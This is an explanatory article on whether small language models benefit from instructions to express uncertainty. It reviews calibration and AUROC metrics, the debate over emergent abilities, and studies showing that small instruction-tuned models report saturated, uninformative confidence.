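# Capability thresholds below which instructions to express uncertainty have no effect

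## What counts as an effect of an instruction to express uncertainty?

An uncertainty instruction is a line in a prompt that asks a language model to state how confident it is, to hedge, or to decline a question when unsure. Developers add them because models tend to give wrong answers in the same fluent tone as right ones. A capability threshold would be a level of size or ability below which the instruction makes no useful difference. The suspicion that one exists is based on a broader claim that some abilities are absent in smaller models and appear suddenly past a certain scale. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that other researchers dispute the suddenness.

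A language model is a program that continues text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its size is usually measured by its number of parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts. A "7B" model has seven billion parameters, and models with up to about 10 billion are considered small. Organisations use small models on their own machines when data are confidential, on devices without a connection, and in pipelines where paying a large model's owner for every query would cost too much.

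Language models are trained in two stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a very large collection of text. The resulting base model may be as likely to continue a question with more questions as with an answer. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. It includes instruction tuning, which is further training on tasks phrased as instructions, and reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's better responses. Developers can then steer the instruction-tuned model with a system prompt, which is text placed before the user's messages that sets rules for the whole conversation. An instruction to express uncertainty can go in the system prompt or in the user's question.

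### Three forms of instruction

The most direct form of the instruction asks for a number: "Answer the question, then state from 0 to 100 how likely your answer is to be right." The resulting score is called verbalized confidence. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) points out that no other confidence score is available to anyone who reaches a model only through a text interface. The choice of scale also matters. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on how models monitor themselves, describes an experiment in which over three quarters of the scores on a 0–100 scale fell on three values. A 0–20 scale gave more informative scores.

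An instruction to hedge asks a model to express doubt in words rather than as a number. In *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) told models that, if uncertain, they should "convey this uncertainty linguistically by precisely hedging this answer". A model that complies might write "possibly 1987" where it would otherwise have written "1987". This is harder to score than a number, because somebody has to decide how much doubt a phrase carries. Yona et al. had a second model estimate, from the wording alone, how probable the answer sounds, and checked those estimates against survey data on how people read such phrases.

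An abstention instruction asks the model to withhold the answer: "If you are not sure, reply 'I don't know'." Some versions add a confidence cut-off, such as 70%, below which the model should not answer. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of abstention, also counts an answer that expresses uncertainty as a partial abstention. The narrower sense is easier to work with, because a hedged answer, unlike a refusal, can still be right or wrong. The survey's measures include coverage (the share of questions the model answers), accuracy on the questions it answers, and over-abstention (the share of answerable questions it declines). Accuracy alone is easy to inflate, since a model that answers one question in a hundred and gets it right scores 100%.

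### Signal, compliance and selectivity

These instructions help only if the model has some information about its own likely errors, follows the instruction, and uses that information to determine where it expresses uncertainty.

The information is the internal signal, which researchers measure in several ways. A model assigns a probability to every token it writes, and the product of these is the probability of the whole answer, so three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 give 0.36. Since each further token can only lower the product, researchers often correct it for length. Other researchers train a simple classifier on the model's activations, the intermediate numbers computed while producing an answer. Yona, Aharoni and Geva drew 20 further answers to each question and took the share that did not contradict the original answer as the model's confidence. These measures are useful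 only to the extent that they differ between right and wrong answers. If all 20 further answers repeat an original wrong answer, the model's confidence by this last measure is 100%, which leaves no uncertainty for an instruction to bring out.

Compliance means that the output changes in the way the instruction asks, regardless of which questions it changes on. It is easy to count, and it is part of general instruction following, which has little to do with self-knowledge. Liu and colleagues note that weaker instruction following may fully explain one study's finding that smaller models were more resistant to prompts asking them to reflect on their own thinking.

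Selectivity is whether hedges, low scores or refusals fall more on wrong answers than on right ones. It requires the model's internal signal of confidence to affect its output. Psychologists who study people's awareness of their own thinking call forming such a signal monitoring and acting on it control. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) describes abstention in models similarly, with an internal estimate of confidence followed by a decision rule that sets how low the estimate may go before the model declines to answer.

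A model can respond to a statement of uncertainty without producing one when it should. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) reports that the confidence stated by instruction-tuned models of 7 to 15 billion parameters did not reflect errors in their own reasoning. But when the researchers inserted a statement of low confidence into that reasoning, the models backtracked, even where the reasoning had been correct, and their performance dropped substantially.

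A finding that an instruction "had no effect" can therefore describe three different failures. If the model does not comply, its output is the same with or without the instruction, even if it has internal information about its likely errors. If it complies but lacks that information, or signal, it hedges without regard to which answers are likely to be wrong. The same happens if the model has the signal but its wording is not linked to it. The text alone cannot distinguish an absent signal from an unused one, so researchers have to examine probabilities, activations or repeated samples. Better training in following instructions might fix a lack of compliance, and training that ties wording to the signal might fix a missing link, but neither gives a model information about its errors that it does not have.

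A model can also hedge selectively by using a shortcut. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) warns that a model may learn a rule such as hedging whenever a question mentions something rare, without drawing on its internal state. This rule would score well on a test that mixes famous and obscure subjects, since errors cluster on the obscure ones, but it would miss every error on a subject that only looks familiar.

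### One hundred questions

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. A developer adds an instruction to hedge when unsure, but the answers themselves stay the same. Three things might happen.

| Outcome | Hedged and right | Hedged and wrong | Right among unhedged answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) No hedges | 0 | 0 | 60 of 100 (60%) |
| (b) 30 hedges at random | 18 | 12 | 42 of 70 (60%) |
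| (c) 30 hedges, mostly on errors | 6 | 24 | 54 of 70 (77%) |

In case (b), the hedges cover 30% of the wrong answers and 30% of the right ones. A reader who relies only on the unhedged answers is still right 60% of the time, as before, and now distrusts 18 correct answers. Anyone skimming the output would nevertheless conclude that the instruction works, because nearly a third of the answers express doubt. The reader benefits only in case (c), where the hedges cover 60% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones.

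The difference matters more if the model abstains on the same 30 questions. Coverage falls to 70% either way, but random refusals lose the user 18 right answers and leave accuracy on the rest at 60%, while selective refusals lose only six and raise accuracy to 77%.

Yona, Aharoni and Geva devised a score for hedging that builds in this distinction. It compares how decisive each answer sounds with how consistent the model is across repeated samples, and it gives each level of consistency equal weight. A model that always sounds decisive gets 0.5, and so does a model whose decisiveness is random, so cases (a) and (b) get the same score. When they instructed GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and other leading commercial models of 2024 to express uncertainty, the models hedged some answers, but the hedges matched the models' consistency only weakly. Compliance without much selectivity is therefore not limited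 to small models, and anyone claiming a threshold has to show that small models do worse than this.

### Scoring stated confidence

When a model states numbers, the first property to check is calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and how often the model is right at that confidence. Of the answers that it marks 80%, four in five should be correct. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts *N* answers into *M* bins of similar confidence and averages the gap:

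$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

*B*<sub>m</sub> is the set of answers in bin *m*, acc is the share of them that are right, and conf is their average stated confidence. A perfect ECE is zero. The result depends on how the analyst draws the bins. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point to a worse problem: a model can push its ECE towards zero by giving its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer. The model above does this if it writes "60%" after each of its 100 answers. They all fall into one bin and the gap is |0.60 − 0.60| = 0, but the reader still can't tell which answers to check.

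The other common measure looks at exactly that. AUROC for error detection (the name comes from the area under a curve used to assess classifiers) is the chance that a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one:

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Pr(s^{+} > s^{-})$$

where *s*<sup>+</sup> is the confidence of a randomly drawn right answer, *s*<sup>−</sup> that of a randomly drawn wrong one, and ties count half. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that the right answer of the pair has the higher score; AUROC is how often the bet wins. The constant 60% gets 0.5, a coin flip. Hedges fit the same formula if an unhedged answer counts as high confidence and a hedged one as low. Cases (a) and (b) then score 0.5. In case (c), 90% of right answers carry no hedge and 60% of wrong ones do, so the right answer wins 54% of pairs and ties in another 42%, which makes 0.54 +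 0.21 = 0.75.

AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence values, so it ignores their level. *Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain* (2025) gives the extreme case of a model with a perfect AUROC whose confidence never exceeds 0.001. A more familiar case is a model that behaves as in (c) but writes "99%" where it would not have hedged and "90%" where it would. Its AUROC is still 0.75, but its ECE is 0.36, and four out of five of the answers it marks "90%" are wrong. If it wrote "77%" and "20%" instead, its ECE would be almost zero. The constant 60% scores better on ECE than the model that writes "99%" and "90%", even though the constant gives no information about where the errors are and the other model does.

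The AUROC needed depends on the use. Yona, Geva and Matias collected published values for factual questions and found most between 0.70 and 0.85. They then simulated a model with an AUROC of 0.71 that gets a quarter of its answers wrong. To reduce its error rate to 5% by abstaining, the model has to withhold 52% of its correct answers. At an AUROC of 0.85, it still has to withhold about 28%. The loss becomes negligible only at about 0.95 or above, which no method they found reaches on questions of this kind.

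Comparisons across model sizes, which any search for a threshold requires, can also mislead. Two models might both write "95%" after every answer, an extreme case of saturation, in which stated confidence stays near the top of the scale whatever the question. If the smaller model is right 60% of the time and the larger 90%, their ECEs are 0.35 and 0.05. They express confidence identically, but a plot of ECE against size would suggest that the larger model is much better at expressing uncertainty. AUROC would be 0.5 for both. However, AUROC also reflects how good a model is at the task itself, as Liu and colleagues note, and when nearly all confidence scores are at the ceiling, it depends on the few that are not. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) encountered this second problem. Psychologists correct for ability at the task with a ratio, meta-*d*′/*d*′.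 The numerator measures how well confidence separates right from wrong answers, the denominator measures performance on the task, and a value of 1 means that confidence uses all the information behind the answers. The correction usually needs a constrained format such as multiple choice.

### Size, compute and ability as yardsticks

Even with a good measure of the effect, a threshold must be stated on some scale, and different scales can give different results. Parameter counts are the easiest to look up for open models, but makers of large commercial models often keep them secret. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) warned in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* that no single quantity captures scale. DeepMind's Chinchilla has a quarter of the parameters of its predecessor Gopher, but DeepMind used about the same amount of computation to train it. The paper lists above-chance performance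 on a few dozen subjects of a large exam benchmark as appearing at 280 billion parameters for Gopher and 70 billion for Chinchilla. A threshold for this ability would therefore differ fourfold between the two models if measured in parameters, but would be about the same if measured in training compute.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the training compute needed for a given level of ability falls about sixfold a year, though the range runs from no fall to fiftyfold. At the central estimate, a threshold that depended only on ability would fall 36-fold in two years when expressed in compute. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*, pretraining once made up 90 to 99% of training compute, but developers now get much of a model's ability from post-training, synthetic data and distillation, in which a smaller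 model learns from the outputs of a larger one. A small distilled model's ability can therefore depend heavily on the compute used to train the larger model, which is why Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their estimate.

Another option is pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) found that it tracks the appearance of abilities better than size or compute, but that losses are not directly comparable between models trained on different text. Pretraining loss also does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining, as Kaplan (2026) observes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. This matters for uncertainty instructions because that reinforcement learning is part of what makes a model follow instructions.

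That leaves ability as benchmarks measure it. Ho and colleagues put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale with the formula

$$\mathrm{score}(m,b) = \sigma\bigl(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\bigr)$$

in which *C*<sub>m</sub> is the ability of model *m*, *D*<sub>b</sub> the difficulty of benchmark *b*, α<sub>b</sub> the steepness with which scores rise, and σ an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. This comes closest to what "capability" means in ordinary speech. But it compresses many skills into one number, and expressing uncertainty is hardly among them: when Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense went through the technical reports of nine recent model families, from GPT-5.5 to OLMo 3, they found dozens of benchmarks and no calibration results. Nor can one assume that it rises in step with the rest. Among the experiments that Liu and colleagues review is one in which models with similar scores on the task differed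 substantially in how well their confidence picked out their errors.

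## Where did the idea of a size threshold come from?

In the early 2020s, researchers noticed that some abilities did not improve steadily as language models grew. Three-digit addition is a standard example. In their survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) report that a model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of these sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. The models' average error in predicting text fell smoothly over the same range, so nobody could have foreseen the jump from that trend.

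In 2022 Wei, Tay and colleagues collected dozens of these cases and called them emergent abilities, meaning abilities that larger models have and smaller ones lack. They also applied the term to techniques for prompting or training a model that do nothing, or do harm, until the model is large enough. An uncertainty instruction counts as a technique here because its effect is the difference between a model's output with and without it.

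Their table gives the scale at which each ability or technique first appeared. Thirteen of its entries are techniques, and their sizes run from 40 million parameters to 280 billion. Two of them bear on uncertainty instructions:

| Entry | Training compute (operations) | Parameters | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following, after finetuning | 1.3 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 68 billion | FLAN (Google) |
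| Calibration via P(True) | 2.6 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 52 billion | Anthropic's model |

Neither of the experiments behind the two rows tested an instruction to express uncertainty, and each found something narrower than its row's label. Together, though, the rows suggest that a model below about 50 billion parameters can neither follow an instruction nor judge whether its answer is right, in which case telling it to express uncertainty would be pointless.

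### FLAN and instruction following

The first row comes from *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, by Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021). They further trained a Google base model with 137 billion parameters on 62 datasets rewritten as instructions, such as "Please translate this sentence to French", and called the result FLAN. To check that the model had learned to follow instructions in general, they grouped the datasets into 12 types of task and tested it only on types left out of its training. FLAN beat GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters and no such training, on 20 of 25 datasets when neither model saw any worked examples.

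They then repeated the procedure on models of 422 million, 2 billion, 8 billion, 68 billion and 137 billion parameters. Instruction tuning improved performance on the unseen tasks at the two largest sizes, but made it worse at 8 billion and below. They suggested, without testing it, that learning about 40 training tasks used up the small models' capacity, while the large models had enough left to also learn how to follow instructions.

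The experiment included no model between 8 and 68 billion parameters, so the change could have happened anywhere in that range, and the table lists the upper end. The instructions also differed from instructions to express uncertainty. Each was usually a single sentence describing the whole task, and the score was accuracy on that task. An uncertainty instruction changes only how the model reports the result. A model might fail at an unfamiliar task described in one sentence and still manage to add "I'm not sure" to an answer it would have given anyway.

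The 68 billion figure was out of date almost immediately. Wei, Tay and colleagues point out that another group had produced similar behaviour in an 11-billion-parameter model with a different architecture. OpenAI had also used people's ratings as feedback to train a 1.3-billion-parameter version of InstructGPT, and raters preferred its answers to those of much larger models. Ratings measure something different from accuracy on unseen tasks, but the model was about a fiftieth of the size in the table.

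### P(True) and self-evaluation

The second row comes from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, by Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic (2022). They studied models of 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters, nearly all of them base models without instruction tuning. The model first answers a question. It then receives a new prompt containing the question, its proposed answer, and a choice between "(A) True" and "(B) False". P(True) is the probability that the model assigns to "(A)" as the next token. It is an internal signal that the prompt helps to bring out, and it differs from verbalized confidence because the researcher reads it from the model's output probabilities instead of its text.

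This self-evaluation improved with model size in almost all cases on trivia, arithmetic, word prediction, mathematics problems and programming. Kadavath and colleagues found that models were substantially more accurate on answers to which they gave a P(True) above 0.5 than they were overall, and that this gap widened as models grew. Larger models were also better at judging answers written by other models.

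The results depended on what the prompt included. With a fixed prompt, the 52-billion-parameter model gave its right answers noticeably higher values than its wrong ones, but the values were badly calibrated and often near 50%. Adding 20 worked examples improved the calibration more than the separation between right and wrong answers. On tasks with short answers, it also helped to show the model five of its own attempts at the question before asking about one of them.

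Some of the size trends are hard to interpret because the smallest models got almost every mathematics and programming problem wrong. They could therefore look well calibrated by giving every answer a probability near zero.

None of this points to a size at which self-evaluation begins. The figure of 52 billion comes from Wei, Tay and colleagues, who used the results to compare P(True) with the more usual method, which looks at the probability a model gives to the correct option in a multiple-choice question. P(True) did better only at the largest size, so the row marks where one method overtakes the other. This can happen without a sudden jump in either method, even if both improve gradually. The next model down had 12 billion parameters, so the crossing could again have been anywhere between those two sizes.

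Two smaller experiments in the same paper are closer to an uncertainty instruction, and both had poor results even at 52 billion parameters. In one, the researchers replaced the last option of multiple-choice questions with "none of the above". Accuracy and calibration both fell sharply. The largest model avoided the new option even when it was correct, and 20 worked examples did not fix this. In the other, they trained models to answer the question "With what confidence could you answer this question?" with a percentage. Early trials of adding examples to the prompt, meant to help this ability carry over to new kinds of question, showed no major gains. The researchers switched to training an extra numerical output, separate from the model's text, to predict whether the model will answer correctly. On trivia questions, at 52 billion parameters, it reached an AUROC of 0.864. The largest model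 thus contained good information about its own errors, which the researchers could extract more easily through the numerical output than by asking for a percentage.

### SelfAware: an instruction tested across sizes

A year later, in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Yin, Sun and colleagues (2023) compared prompts with and without an uncertainty instruction on models of different sizes. Their dataset, SelfAware, has 1,032 questions that nobody can answer, such as whether humans will ever discover alien life, and 2,337 similar-looking questions that can be answered from Wikipedia. They tested 20 models, including four sizes each of GPT-3 and InstructGPT, with three prompts. The direct prompt contained only the question. The instructed prompt added that if a question is unanswerable, "it is appropriate to say, 'The answer is unknown.'" The in-context prompt included six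 worked examples, three of which ended in that phrase.

A program then checked each reply for wording close to any of 16 reference sentences, such as "It is impossible to know". The score was F1, which combines recall (the share of unanswerable questions that got an uncertain reply) and precision (the share of uncertain replies that were to unanswerable questions).

F1 rose with size under all three prompts, most clearly with worked examples. For davinci, the largest GPT-3 model, the examples improved the score by 27.96% over the bare question. GPT-4, tested on a sample of 100 questions, scored 75.47% without examples, while two human volunteers averaged 84.93%. Size was not the only influence, since Vicuna, an instruction-tuned version of LLaMA with 13 billion parameters, scored higher under the instructed prompt than the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA base model.

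The study found a gradual rise and no threshold, but F1 is a poor measure here of how selectively a model expresses uncertainty. Because 31% of the questions are unanswerable, a model that replied "The answer is unknown" to everything would have a recall of 100%, a precision of 31% and an F1 of 47%. A model that expressed uncertainty on a random 10% of questions would have an F1 of 15%. F1 could therefore rise from 15% to 47% just because models followed the instruction more often, even if they got no better at telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones. GPT-4's score is well above 47%, so indiscriminate replies can't explain it, but a small model's low score could come from not following the instruction or from trouble telling the questions apart.

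The label "answerable" causes a further problem for small models. Yin and colleagues also measured how often models got the answerable questions right. The smallest InstructGPT model (text-ada-001) answered 2.48% correctly, the largest of that series (text-davinci-001) 10.61%, and GPT-4 42.64%. If the smallest model had expressed uncertainty whenever it lacked the answer, it would have done so on more than 97% of the answerable questions, and the scoring would have counted each of those replies as a mistake. The test rewards recognising questions that have no known answer, and a shortcut based on the type of question is enough for that.

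### Do the jumps come from the scoring?

By then the sudden jumps themselves were in doubt. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), argued that many of them come from the way researchers score the answers. Their argument starts from the smooth curve. Suppose the chance *p* that a model gets a single token right rises steadily with its number of parameters *N*:

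$$p(N) = \exp\!\left(-\left(\tfrac{N}{c}\right)^{\alpha}\right), \qquad c>0,\ \alpha<0$$

If an answer is *L* tokens long and counts only when every token is right, then accuracy is roughly

$$\mathrm{accuracy}(N) \approx p(N)^{L}$$

If an answer is five tokens long and three models get each token right with probability 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, they get the whole answer right 3%, 17% and 59% of the time, which looks like an ability appearing late. Counting the wrong tokens in the same outputs gives averages of 2.5, 1.5 and 0.5, which fall on a straight line.

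Small tests make the effect worse, because a model with 3% accuracy will often score zero on a test of 20 questions. When Schaeffer and colleagues generated more test questions for two arithmetic tasks, every GPT-3 model they tried scored above chance, including the small ones. They also found that two metrics accounted for more than 92% of the claimed cases of emergence on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks. One metric requires the output to match the target exactly, and the other gives a point only if the model assigns the highest probability to the correct option.

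Wei, Tay and colleagues had partly anticipated this. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the probability of the right answer improved with model size even where accuracy stayed at chance. They considered all-or-nothing scoring at best an incomplete explanation for emergence, partly because abilities also emerged on classification tasks, where no long answer has to be right in every token. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that multiple-choice scoring is all-or-nothing too, since the correct option earns no credit for gaining probability until it overtakes the wrong ones. When they rescored Google's LaMDA models with the Brier score, the squared gap between the probabilities a model gives and the correct answer, the jumps disappeared.

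Later work challenges the simplest version of this view. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* applied the Brier score and the probability of the correct option to two large exam benchmarks, and both still showed a jump once pretraining loss fell below a certain point. Berti and colleagues object to counting wrong tokens in arithmetic. A model that writes 2724 when the correct sum is 9724 gets only one token wrong, but its answer is off by 7,000.

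A third account attributes many of the jumps to chance in training. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared models that differed only in their random starting values and the order of their training data. On several tasks, the models fell into two groups, those that had learned the task and those that had not, with few in between. The share that had learned it rose smoothly with size. Anyone who trains only one model at each size will therefore see a jump or a gradual rise, depending on which group each model falls into. Berti and colleagues add that the two groups remained visible under a continuous metric. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) found the same kind of sudden, random success during the training of very small models, with 14 to 410 million parameters, when a model learned which earlier tokens to use for the task.

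Scores appear to change even more smoothly with size across large collections of models. Berti and colleagues describe an analysis by Sun and Wang (2025) of two public leaderboards, with 1,186 and 4,569 models. None of the 12 benchmarks showed a sharp transition with size. On one of them, the instruction-following test IFEval, scores even declined among the largest models.

These findings are compatible if individual models acquire some abilities abruptly while the likelihood of having them rises gradually with size. Both rows of the 2022 table rest on four or five sizes, apparently with one pretrained model at each, which is too few to show whether the change is abrupt or gradual. The scoring argument cannot explain away the FLAN result, however. In Schaeffer and colleagues' model, accuracy rises whenever *p* does, so all-or-nothing scoring can exaggerate the gap between a tuned and an untuned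 model but cannot turn a gain into a loss. The tuning probably did harm Google's 8-billion-parameter model, though the change from harm to benefit could have been gradual.

### Three smooth rises that look like a threshold

The same arithmetic applies to uncertainty instructions, even when the answers are one token long. For an instruction to work on a wrong answer, the model must have some signal that the answer may be wrong, follow the instruction, and base its wording on that signal. If each condition holds independently on 30% of wrong answers in a small model, 60% in a medium one and 90% in a large one, the share of wrong answers that the model flags for the right reason is the product of the three rates, or about 3%, 22% and 73%.

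| Each component | All three, if independent | All three, if they always succeed on the same answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.3 |
| 0.6 | 0.22 | 0.6 |
| 0.9 | 0.73 | 0.9 |

Each component rises by the same amount at each step, but the product goes up eightfold and then a little over threefold. On a chart, the small model appears to be at zero and the large one appears to have gained an ability. A test with only 20 wrong answers would strengthen that impression, because the small model would have a 58% chance of flagging none of them for the right reason. The researcher might then report that the instruction had no effect.

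The last column shows how much the result depends on the three components succeeding independently. If they always succeed on the same answers, the combined rate is no lower than each component's rate, and it rises in a straight line. Real models probably fall between these two cases, since an obviously hard question may both produce a clear signal and prompt the model to hedge. The example therefore shows only that smooth causes can produce a threshold-like curve.

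A smooth explanation for the 3% doesn't make the small model more useful to the people using it. All-or-nothing scoring is reasonable here, because a signal that never reaches the text doesn't help a reader. But the explanation affects what a developer can do. Components of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.03 have almost the same product as three components of 0.3. In the first case, raising the weak component to 0.9 would raise the product from 0.02 to 0.73. In the second, raising one component to 0.9 would raise the product only to 0.08, and a test might not detect the improvement. A flat result from an uncertainty instruction is consistent with either case, so it is weak evidence about whether the model needs to be larger.

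### Why the parameter counts have aged

Even if the table's thresholds were sharp, its sizes would not apply to small models trained since. Training compute is roughly six operations per parameter per token of training text, a rule that reproduces the table's figures. According to Wei, Tay and colleagues, the model of about 8 billion parameters on which FLAN's tuning failed had been trained on 132 billion tokens. A model of that size would need about 2.5 trillion tokens, 19 times as many, to match the compute listed in the first row, and about 5 trillion to match the second. Google's 8-billion-parameter PaLM model was already trained on 780 billion tokens in 2022, and developers now routinely train small models on trillions.

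Models trained with the same compute do not necessarily have the same abilities, but training a model for longer does lower its pretraining loss. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes a proposal to define emergence by that loss, so that an ability is emergent if models with lower loss have it and models with higher loss do not. Berti and colleagues describe the experiments behind the proposal, in which models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters performed about equally well on many tasks when their losses were equal. On this view, the parameter count in the table is the size at which models trained with the methods of the time reached a low enough loss.

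Better data and design can also reduce the size required. Wei, Tay and colleagues list 14 BIG-Bench tasks on which LaMDA, with 137 billion parameters, and GPT-3, with 175 billion, did little better than chance. PaLM beat chance on them with 62 billion parameters and less training compute. The size required has also fallen on the exam benchmark MMLU. In 2022, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing on it. In Sun and Wang's later analysis, which places MMLU in the easier group of benchmarks, the gains from increasing size on that group had already become unpredictable beyond about 7 billion parameters.

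Size probably still limits how much a model knows. Wei, Tay and colleagues suggest that answering factual questions from memory may require enough parameters to store the facts. A small model would then be wrong more often, but that is a different problem from being unable to indicate which of its answers are doubtful.

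## What do small models answer when asked how confident they are?

The simplest uncertainty instruction asks for a number, and small models nearly always give a high one. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, Jianru Shen gave such a prompt to eleven instruction-tuned models: Qwen2.5 in five sizes from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, Gemma 3 in three sizes from 1 to 12 billion, and Llama 3 in three sizes from 1 to 8 billion. Each model had to answer multiple-choice questions with a letter and a whole number for its confidence. The questions came from ARC-Challenge, which covers school science, and TruthfulQA, whose wrong options repeat common misconceptions. The models made 25,168 predictions in all.

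In the version of TruthfulQA that Shen used, the right option came first in all 817 questions, so a model that always chose the first option would have scored 100%, and its high confidence would have looked justified. Shen shuffled the options, which cut the score for always choosing the first one to 24.8%.

Ten of the eleven models, including the smallest, which has half a billion parameters, followed the format exactly in more than 96% of replies. Llama 3.2 1B did so in only 27.7%, although Shen could still recover a confidence score from 71.6% of its replies. Stated confidence hardly varied with model size, and the median was between 80 and 100 for every model on both tests.

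| Qwen2.5 size | ARC accuracy | ARC ECE | ARC AUROC | TruthfulQA accuracy | TruthfulQA ECE | TruthfulQA AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 33.7% | 0.497 | 0.522 | 22.4% | 0.631 | 0.477 |
| 1.5B | 66.5% | 0.210 | 0.492 | 42.9% | 0.412 | 0.495 |
| 3B | 75.0% | 0.229 | 0.554 | 59.0% | 0.389 | 0.537 |
| 7B | 87.9% | 0.043 | 0.579 | 69.2% | 0.211 | 0.581 |
| 14B | 91.8% | 0.023 | 0.655 | 78.5% | 0.129 | 0.629 |

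On ARC, expected calibration error (ECE) falls more than twentyfold from the smallest model to the largest. Shen attributes this to accuracy rising towards the level of confidence that the smaller models already reported, rather than to larger models reporting less confidence.

AUROC improves much less. The four models below 2 billion parameters score between 0.477 and 0.531, about what guessing would give. The best result at any size is 0.655, below the range of 0.70 to 0.85 that Yona, Geva and Matias found for most published methods on factual questions. The rise is also uneven. Gemma 3 12B had an AUROC of 0.509 on ARC, where it got 89.2% of the questions right, but 0.640 on TruthfulQA. When Shen reworded the prompt for three of the models, their median confidence on TruthfulQA stayed at 90 to 95, while their accuracy ranged from 27% to 78%.

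### Why temperature scaling cannot repair the scores

If the numbers are too high, a developer might try to correct them afterwards. The usual method is temperature scaling, which replaces each stated confidence *c* (written as a fraction) with

$$\hat{c} = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\operatorname{logit}(c)}{T}\right), \qquad \operatorname{logit}(c) = \ln\frac{c}{1-c}$$

where σ is the S-shaped function that reverses the logit, and *T* is a positive number, the temperature, chosen to make ECE as small as possible on questions with known answers. A temperature of 1 changes nothing, and higher ones pull every score towards one half. A stated 0.90 becomes 0.75 at *T* = 2, 0.55 at *T* = 10 and 0.505 at *T* = 100.

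No temperature can take it below one half. If *c* is above 1/2, its logit is positive. Dividing a positive number by a positive *T* leaves it positive, and σ of a positive number is always above 1/2. Suppose, then, that a model states more than 50% every time but is right less than half the time. Its average corrected confidence remains above 1/2, and

$$\mathrm{ECE} \;\ge\; \text{average } \hat{c} - \mathrm{acc} \;>\; \tfrac{1}{2} - \mathrm{acc}$$

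The first inequality holds because ECE adds up the absolute gap in each bin, so overconfidence in one bin cannot cancel underconfidence in another. ECE is therefore never smaller than the gap between average confidence and average accuracy.

Qwen2.5 0.5B got 22.4% of the TruthfulQA questions right, so the limit is 0.5 − 0.224 = 0.276. Shen searched temperatures up to 100, and the best one reduced the model's ECE from 0.631 to 0.283. In eight of the 22 pairings of model and test, all with accuracy below 50%, the search reached the top of its range, as it did here. According to the paper's abstract, all eight came within one percentage point of the limit, but its results table shows five within one point and three between 1.5 and 3 points above.

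Another method, Platt scaling, avoids the limit by adding a constant inside σ. If that constant is about −1.24 and the stated score has almost no weight, every answer from this model gets a confidence of about 22%, which matches its average accuracy. Platt scaling reduced the model's ECE to 0.060, but it keeps the scores in the same order, so AUROC stays at 0.477. Shen therefore adds a statistical certificate for deciding when a model may answer without a human.

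The correction also has to be fitted separately for each model and test. The best temperature for Qwen2.5 7B was 0.97 on ARC, which is almost no correction, and 8.94 on TruthfulQA. The model's accuracy was 19 points lower on TruthfulQA than on ARC, but its stated confidence fell by much less.

### Seven models at the top of the scale

*Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* reports an even more lopsided result on questions without answer options. Jon-Paul Cacioli gave 524 trivia questions to seven instruction-tuned models, including Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen2.5 3B and Gemma 2 9B, with the instruction "After your answer, state your confidence as a percentage from 0 to 100." Cacioli had preregistered a prediction that more than 60% of the confidence scores would be 95 or higher. The average share was 91.7%, and individual models ranged from 72.4% to 96.8%,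 although most of them answered only 59 to 76% of the questions correctly.

Cacioli then applied a screen adapted from clinical psychology, where similar checks identify questionnaires that people filled in without regard to the questions. The screen splits the scores at 50 into low and high. A model fails, for instance, if more than 95% of its scores are on one side, or if nearly all its wrong answers get a high score. Cacioli had predicted that at least four of the seven models would fail, and all seven did. Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B never gave a score below 50 in more than 500 replies each.

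The dividing line at 50 makes this a strict test. A model that wrote 98 or 99 after every right answer and 70 after every wrong one would have a perfect AUROC but still fail, because it never went below 50. The tested models' AUROCs ranged from 0.527 for Qwen2.5 3B to 0.683 for Llama 3.1 8B, so "invalid" does not mean that the scores were pure noise.

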